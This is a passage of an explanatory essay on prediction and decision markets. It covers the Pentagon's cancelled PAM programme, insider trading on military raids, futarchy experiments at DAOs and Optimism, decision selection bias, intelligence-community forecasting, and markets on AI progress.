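It is hard to tell how common such trading is. Smiley quotes comments to the CFTC from Joshua Mitts of Columbia and Moran Ofir of the University of Haifa, who screened more than 210,000 suspicious pairings of an account with a market and identified about $143 million in "aggregate anomalous profit". That figure is a statistical estimate, not a finding that anyone broke the law. Mitts and Ofir warn that informed trading can look like ordinary price discovery. Someone who bets heavily just before a raid may have seen a secret order, or may have read the news carefully and been lucky.

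Registered exchanges have also had cases of alleged trading on confidential information. In February 2026, the CFTC's enforcement division issued an advisory after one exchange closed two such cases, according to Mayer Brown. The next month, the division's director, David Miller, gave a speech partly about insider trading in prediction markets. The agency's chairman, Selig (2026), attached the speech to his testimony to a House committee in April.

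There is much less evidence of sabotage. Eric Zitzewitz, an economist at Dartmouth, mentioned in comments to the CFTC that someone may have tampered with an airport weather station to change the result of a contract on the day's highest temperature. If so, this is the kind of one-person sabotage that Hanson conceded was a worry, but it is far less serious than staging an attack to win a bet. Zitzewitz argued that the great majority of economically useful markets do not have these problems.

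The soldier's case points to a danger that was not prominent in the 2003 debate. Wyden and Dorgan worried about terrorists and amateurs, but if the charges are right, the person who traded on secret information was one of the government's own soldiers. The case would then also be some evidence for DARPA's original theory that a market can draw out information that only a few people have, although here the Pentagon wanted that information kept secret. PAM's bet limits would have made such a leak much less profitable.

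An April letter published by the Office of Senator Merkley (2026) urged the CFTC to treat contracts on elections, war and terrorism as against the public interest. The final rule mostly does this for war and terrorism but doesn't address elections.

### Should governments tolerate leaks through prices?

Hanson argues that governments should treat leaks through markets like leaks to journalists. A government can punish an official who gives secrets to a newspaper, but it does not normally close the newspaper, because readers benefit from learning what officials know. An insider who trades on a secret also informs the public, by moving the price. On this view, the government should pursue the person who broke a promise of secrecy and leave the market alone.

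Harry Crane of Rutgers made a similar argument in comments that Smiley quotes. Crane distinguishes "information advantage" from "outcome control", which is roughly the difference between insider trading and sabotage. He wants regulators to focus on people who can control the outcome, and to leave organisations to guard their own secrets. He argues that markets become accurate because some traders know more than others, and that banning the use of that advantage would leave only speculation and gambling.

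The main reply is that an enemy can learn of a raid from a market price in time to respond. A journalist who learns of a raid can hold the story until the troops are home, but the price moves as soon as an insider trades, and the target can see it. After the Maduro trades, Senator Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada argued to the CFTC that foreign adversaries could use markets tied to military operations "to their advantage".

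The chance to profit makes the problem worse. Suppose a contract on a leader's capture costs 5 cents and pays $1 if he is captured. A soldier who knows that a raid is coming can turn $1,000 into $20,000 if his purchase doesn't move the price. At 50 cents, he would get only $2,000. The reward is therefore greatest when the raid would be a complete surprise, which is also when a warning would do the most damage.

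How much an enemy would learn is less certain. A price can rise for many reasons, and Rasooly and Rozzi's purchases on Manifold, which reflected no information, still affected prices weeks later. A leader who hid at every jump would respond to many false alarms. But hiding for a night is a small burden compared with being captured, so even an unreliable warning could be worth acting on. Maduro's capture shows only that the betting did not give that operation away.

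The comparison with journalism works well for secrets that would only embarrass a government, such as a private official view that a war is going badly, but poorly for an operation that depends on a few hours of surprise. Most of PAM's markets were more likely to reveal embarrassing secrets than to expose an operation, because a quarterly index of Syrian instability would reveal very little about a raid planned for that night. Its "special events" were more dangerous, since a contract naming one person and one deadline would show that person what to watch for.

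## Does the story hold lessons for futarchy and for forecasting AI?

Robin Hanson had suggested a much larger use for conditional bets before DARPA asked for proposals. His working paper *Shall We Vote On Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* proposed futarchy, a form of government in which voters choose the goals and decision markets determine the policies. *Idea Futures Publications*, a list of writings on betting markets, dates the paper to July 2000.

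*Futarchy*, a short manifesto by Hanson, describes a system in which elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and calculate it after the fact. For each proposal, one conditional market would forecast the measure if the proposal became law, and another would forecast it if the proposal failed. If traders expected a welfare score of 104 with a new tax and 100 without it, the tax would become law. Hanson thinks GDP might do as a first measure and that representatives could later add things like health, leisure and inequality.

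PAM would have tested the forecasting part of futarchy without giving prices any power over decisions. Hanson's June 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, show how a trader could split a dollar into four contracts, one for each combination of war or no war and US troops moved or left in place. If a contract on "troops move and war follows" sells for 6 cents and one on "troops move" sells for 30 cents, the implied chance of war after a move is 6/30, or 20%. A similar calculation gives the chance of war if the troops stay. Under the heading "Troop Move Decision Advice", Hanson tells the reader to compare the two chances.

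No official would have had to take that advice. PAM also had no overall welfare score, so somebody would still have had to weigh unrest in Saudi Arabia against the price of oil. If PAM had gone well, it would have been evidence that conditional prices can inform officials, but it would not have shown that those prices should replace officials.

### What crypto organisations have found

Some DAOs (decentralised autonomous organisations) are now trying something closer to futarchy. Their members hold crypto tokens and make joint decisions through software. *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, published in October 2026 by Galaxy, itself a crypto firm, reports that decision markets govern $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, or about $2.3 million each. An earlier Galaxy report, *The State of Onchain Futarchy*, counted 1,648 participants in four decisions at one DAO, Sanctum, but warned that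 hopes of free tokens may have inflated the number. These figures measure how much people use the markets, not whether the markets improve decisions.

Optimism, which has a network of linked blockchains called the Superchain, tried to find that out in 2025. It had a decision market and its usual committee, the Grants Council, each choose five of the same 22 projects for grants of 100,000 Optimism tokens. The goal was to increase the value of users' deposits in Superchain projects. After removing 4,122 suspected bots, Optimism had 430 forecasters, who traded with play money on how much each project's deposits would grow in 84 days.

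The market and the Council agreed on two projects. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that the market's picks attracted about $32.5 million more in deposits than the Council's, mainly because of one project that the Council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The market's picks included the two best performers and also the worst. Because the two sets of picks differed by only three projects, this is very little evidence that the market chose better.

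The forecasts were far too high. Those for the market's five winners added up to about $239 million, while a commenter on the findings put the actual gain at about $31 million. The market's first choice, Rocket Pool, had a forecast of $59 million but stayed at zero, apparently because people were confused about which deposits counted. Optimism suspects that play money gave traders no reason to avoid inflated predictions, and that some traded to win grants for projects they favoured. Hanson concluded in his 2002 slides that people with a stake in the decision would make prices less accurate without pushing them consistently in one direction. Optimism's forecasts were consistently too high, but that may be due more to play money than to a flaw in his model.

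The comparison with the Council is also disputed. The same commenter, who had taken part in the Council's selection, complained that its members had little information beyond a list of names. Optimism replied that the Council had been free to gather information as it normally did.

Another problem is that the market ranked projects by how much they would grow, so a project that was going to grow anyway could beat one that needed the money. A separate study, Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, found that the apparent effect of a grant was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for each project's earlier trend.

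### When the prices mistake correlation for cause

Futarchy proper avoids that mistake by comparing forecasts with and without the policy, but this comparison can also mislead. Suppose Saudi Arabia is equally likely to be calm or tense. The US government can tell which, and it withdraws its troops in 80% of calm cases and 20% of tense ones. Unrest follows in 10% of calm cases and 50% of tense ones, whether or not the troops leave.

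In a hypothetical set of 100 such cases, the troops leave in 50, of which 40 are calm and 10 are tense. Unrest follows in 4 of the calm cases and 5 of the tense ones, or 18% overall. The troops stay in the other 50, of which 10 are calm and 40 are tense. Unrest follows in 1 of the calm cases and 20 of the tense ones, or 42% overall. Traders who understand all this but can't tell whether the country is calm will correctly price unrest at 18% if the troops leave and 42% if they stay. An official might conclude from these prices that withdrawal prevents unrest, when it has no effect.

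The gap exists because Washington knows something that the traders don't. If everyone knew the country was tense, both prices would be 50%, and if everyone knew it was calm, both would be 10%. Hanson calls the problem "decision selection bias". In slides from a year before PAM's cancellation, he proposed letting decision-makers and their advisers trade, so that prices include what they know. He also advised telling traders exactly when the decision will come and using the prices from just before it. He thought serious cases of this bias were uncommon.

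Letting the advisers trade would have been awkward for PAM because it would have meant encouraging people who plan troop movements to bet on the consequences. An adviser's purchase could have revealed a military secret, much like the soldier's alleged bets on Maduro.

Another remedy is to make some decisions at random. If a coin toss settled whether the troops left, the mix of calm and tense cases would be the same whether they left or stayed, and both prices would be 30%. Governments won't decide troop movements this way, but they might accept something milder. Hanson's blog post *Decision Selection Bias* suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead, because dropping a good idea occasionally does less harm than adopting a bad one. This would mainly improve the forecasts of what happens without a change. A reader asked whether the bets would also have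 to be conditional on the rejection being random. They probably would, because otherwise the few random rejections would be mixed in with the ordinary ones. The method suits an organisation that gives out many small grants much better than a government deciding whether to keep troops in Saudi Arabia.

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues that the problem remains even if officials promise to do whatever the market favours and so can't act on private knowledge. Dynomight imagines a market that chooses which of two coins to flip. Contracts on the chosen coin pay $1 for heads, and buyers of the other coin's contracts get their money back. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails.

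Coin A is the better choice, but contracts on coin B are worth more if the truth about B may come out before the market closes. If B turns out to be the heads coin, its price rises, the market chooses it and its buyers collect $1. If it turns out to be the tails coin, its price collapses and they get a refund. B's contracts are therefore worth far more than 59 cents. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment, and Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* quotes Dynomight's report that traders bid B well above A.

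In that experiment the truth about B came out a day before the close, so the final prices were sound. Dynomight then devised a version where they might not be. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and an equal chance that the truth about B comes out, so half the time the market closes before the truth is known. A trader who cares only about average winnings should pay about 74 cents for B, so the market picks the wrong coin. The mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but by the same arithmetic B would still be priced above A if its chance of being the heads coin were only 45%.

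Hanson accepts that the prices in both versions are biased. He replies that in both, new information arrives after traders set prices but before the decision, and that this can be avoided. If the time of the decision is uncertain, he would run a new market just before each possible time, with "wait" as a third option beside A and B. This seems right for the coins, but officials may discuss a troop withdrawal for months while intelligence arrives every day, and a new set of markets each time would divide PAM's traders among even more markets.

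Dynomight also offers a proof that no payout formula can fix the problem as long as the market cancels bets on low-priced options. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, but wants people to read them like observational statistics, where a link between vitamin D and long life may only mean that healthier people have more vitamin D. That would have been a reasonable way to use the prices in an advisory market like PAM. The objection is much more serious for futarchy, where nobody is supposed to overrule the prices.

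Cancelled bets cause another problem. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) summarises a result by Othman and Sandholm: in some decision markets, a fully informed trader who doesn't care about the outcome can profit by getting a worse option chosen. Suppose policy A has an 80% chance of success and trades at 80 cents, while policy B has a 60% chance but trades at 20. The trader can't make money on A because its price is already right. But just before the close, they can buy B until its price reaches nearly 60 cents and sell A until its price falls below B's. The market then chooses B, for which the trader paid less than it was worth, and cancels the losing sales of A. Giving every option some chance of being chosen would make those sales risky, which is another argument for randomness.

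### Forecasting without cash

Some of PAM's successors dropped cash bets. In 2012, Hanson announced the launch of DAGGRE, a play-money market with more than 100 questions of interest to US intelligence. Its users could trade on combinations of events, and in the blog post *At Loooooong Last*, Hanson called it the demonstration he had wanted people to see in 2003. DAGGRE paid people for taking part, regardless of accuracy, which he admitted gave less reason to trust its prices.

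US intelligence agencies had opened a larger prediction market on their classified network in 2010. It used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest, and about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts before its funding expired in 2020. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, describe its forecasts as more accurate than those in traditional intelligence reports. The study behind that claim found the market's probabilities were on average 11 percentage points closer to the truth. A published reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, objects that analysts writing reports face much more pressure to answer for their judgments, which makes a direct comparison hard to interpret.

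IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, also paid for a forecasting tournament from 2010 to 2015. Participants stated probabilities directly instead of trading. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, trained its forecasters, put them in groups and gave more weight to forecasts from those with the best records. Samotin and colleagues report that the project's forecasts were more accurate than the classified market's.

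Hardly anyone used the market or the tournament's forecasts. One interviewee guessed that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market, and no interviewee knew of a report that had used the tournament's forecasts. The National Intelligence Council took charge of the market for a while, then returned it to IARPA, which decided that running a mature system was not a research agency's job. DARPA is also a research agency, so PAM would probably have needed another part of the government to adopt it.

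Several advocates of prediction markets cite PAM. Wolfers and Zitzewitz's *Prediction Markets* (2004), an early survey, opens with it. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) recalls that PAM's cancellation led to a bet with Wolfers over whether forecasts need real money behind them. They compared Servan-Schreiber's play-money market with a real-money one over more than 200 American football games, in a contest that also had 1,947 individual entrants. The play-money market came sixth and the real-money market eighth. Servan-Schreiber has made a living from prediction markets for 25 years, and many football fans study the game for free, while few people study Syrian politics that way. Still, the result suggests that PAM might have worked without cash. These citations show that advocates remember PAM, but not that it influenced IARPA's programmes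 or Metaculus.

### Betting on AI

Metaculus also collects probabilities without cash bets, and it has long-running questions on when AI will match people across a broad range of tasks. To settle such a question, somebody has to define "general AI" by a list of tests, and a reader who thinks they are the wrong tests has little use for the forecast date.

A 2026 study in the magazine Asterisk examined whether Kalshi and Polymarket produce useful information, including on AI. The author started with about 194,000 markets from January 2024 to March 2026, then removed sports, crypto prices, entertainment and other subjects with little public value, which left 13,500. The author then used AI tools to find 6,797 markets that could be useful if they were accurate and had the right readers, and to sort them by purpose.

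Traders bet about $25 million on a few dozen AI markets, compared with $3.8 billion on markets that track risks such as wars and bank failures. Most of the AI money was on which company would have the top model on a given date. Kalshi's weekly version uses the rankings on Arena, a site where users vote for the answers they prefer. The author thinks that a week is too short to help with any decision and that Arena is a poor measure of quality. The author also can't see what a company choosing a supplier or an official writing rules would learn from these markets.

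More money might not make the markets much more accurate. The study found that markets with more trading were more accurate among those that lasted at least 90 days, but it found no significant relationship among shorter ones, which made up about three-quarters of the sample. The accuracy of the useful markets had not improved since early 2025.

The author says that Metaculus has made thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with "minimal institutional impact", and that decision-makers have not adopted its conditional questions either. The author used to be Metaculus's chief technology officer and now runs FutureSearch, a competitor that sells AI forecasting. The article ends by predicting that people will prefer to ask a chatbot. The author used FutureSearch's tools for the sorting and decided what counted as useful. This commercial interest doesn't affect the trading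 volumes, but the conclusion that markets have failed to find readers suits the author's business.

Better AI questions would probably be conditional, which would bring back the troop problem. Suppose traders forecast serious AI accidents with and without a new licensing law. Congress is more likely to pass such a law after a frightening accident, when more accidents may be coming, so the prices could make licensing look dangerous even if it reduced accidents.

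### Disgust or lack of demand?

Public disgust can explain why PAM never opened, but not why analysts hardly cited the classified market. That market had no cash and no public website, and it lasted ten years without a scandal like PAM's.

Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals how such projects could become permanent. The most common obstacle, raised in 60% of interviews, was bureaucratic politics: analysts gained nothing by citing the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them. Interviewees also mentioned decision-makers' lack of interest (56%) and people not knowing how accurate the forecasts were (48%). One said that few big decisions depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%. These are the opinions of a small group who already knew the programmes, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

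Some answers support Hanson's theory that markets threaten high-status people. One interviewee called crowd forecasting disruptive because it gives a junior analyst's view the same weight as a senior analyst's. But many thought a single powerful champion could solve the problem, which would be surprising if the resentment were very strong. PAM had a champion with a budget, John Poindexter, but his reputation contributed to its cancellation.

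Disgust hardly seems to matter for prediction markets about AI at the moment. Few people are outraged by a bet on which company has the best chatbot, though a contract on deaths from an AI-assisted terrorist attack would revive the objections of 2003. People do trade on the commercial markets, but mostly for entertainment.

Demand is stronger for PAM's original subject. The Asterisk study names energy traders and shipping companies as the clearest beneficiaries of markets on the 2026 Iran war, and newspapers quote the prices. In June 2025, when many Middle East experts doubted that the US would strike Iran's nuclear sites, prediction markets put the chance of strikes that week at 58%, and the bombers were already on their way. But DARPA had wanted early warning of surprises, and the author sees these markets as good at following known risks but poor at finding new ones, because a story usually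 has to be big before enough people trade on it.

At least one government at war takes forecasts from the public. According to Servan-Schreiber, the Swedish Defence Research Agency and the Ukrainian government collect predictions from 20,000 volunteers around the world and send the predictions directly to Ukrainian intelligence. The volunteers state probabilities and don't place bets.
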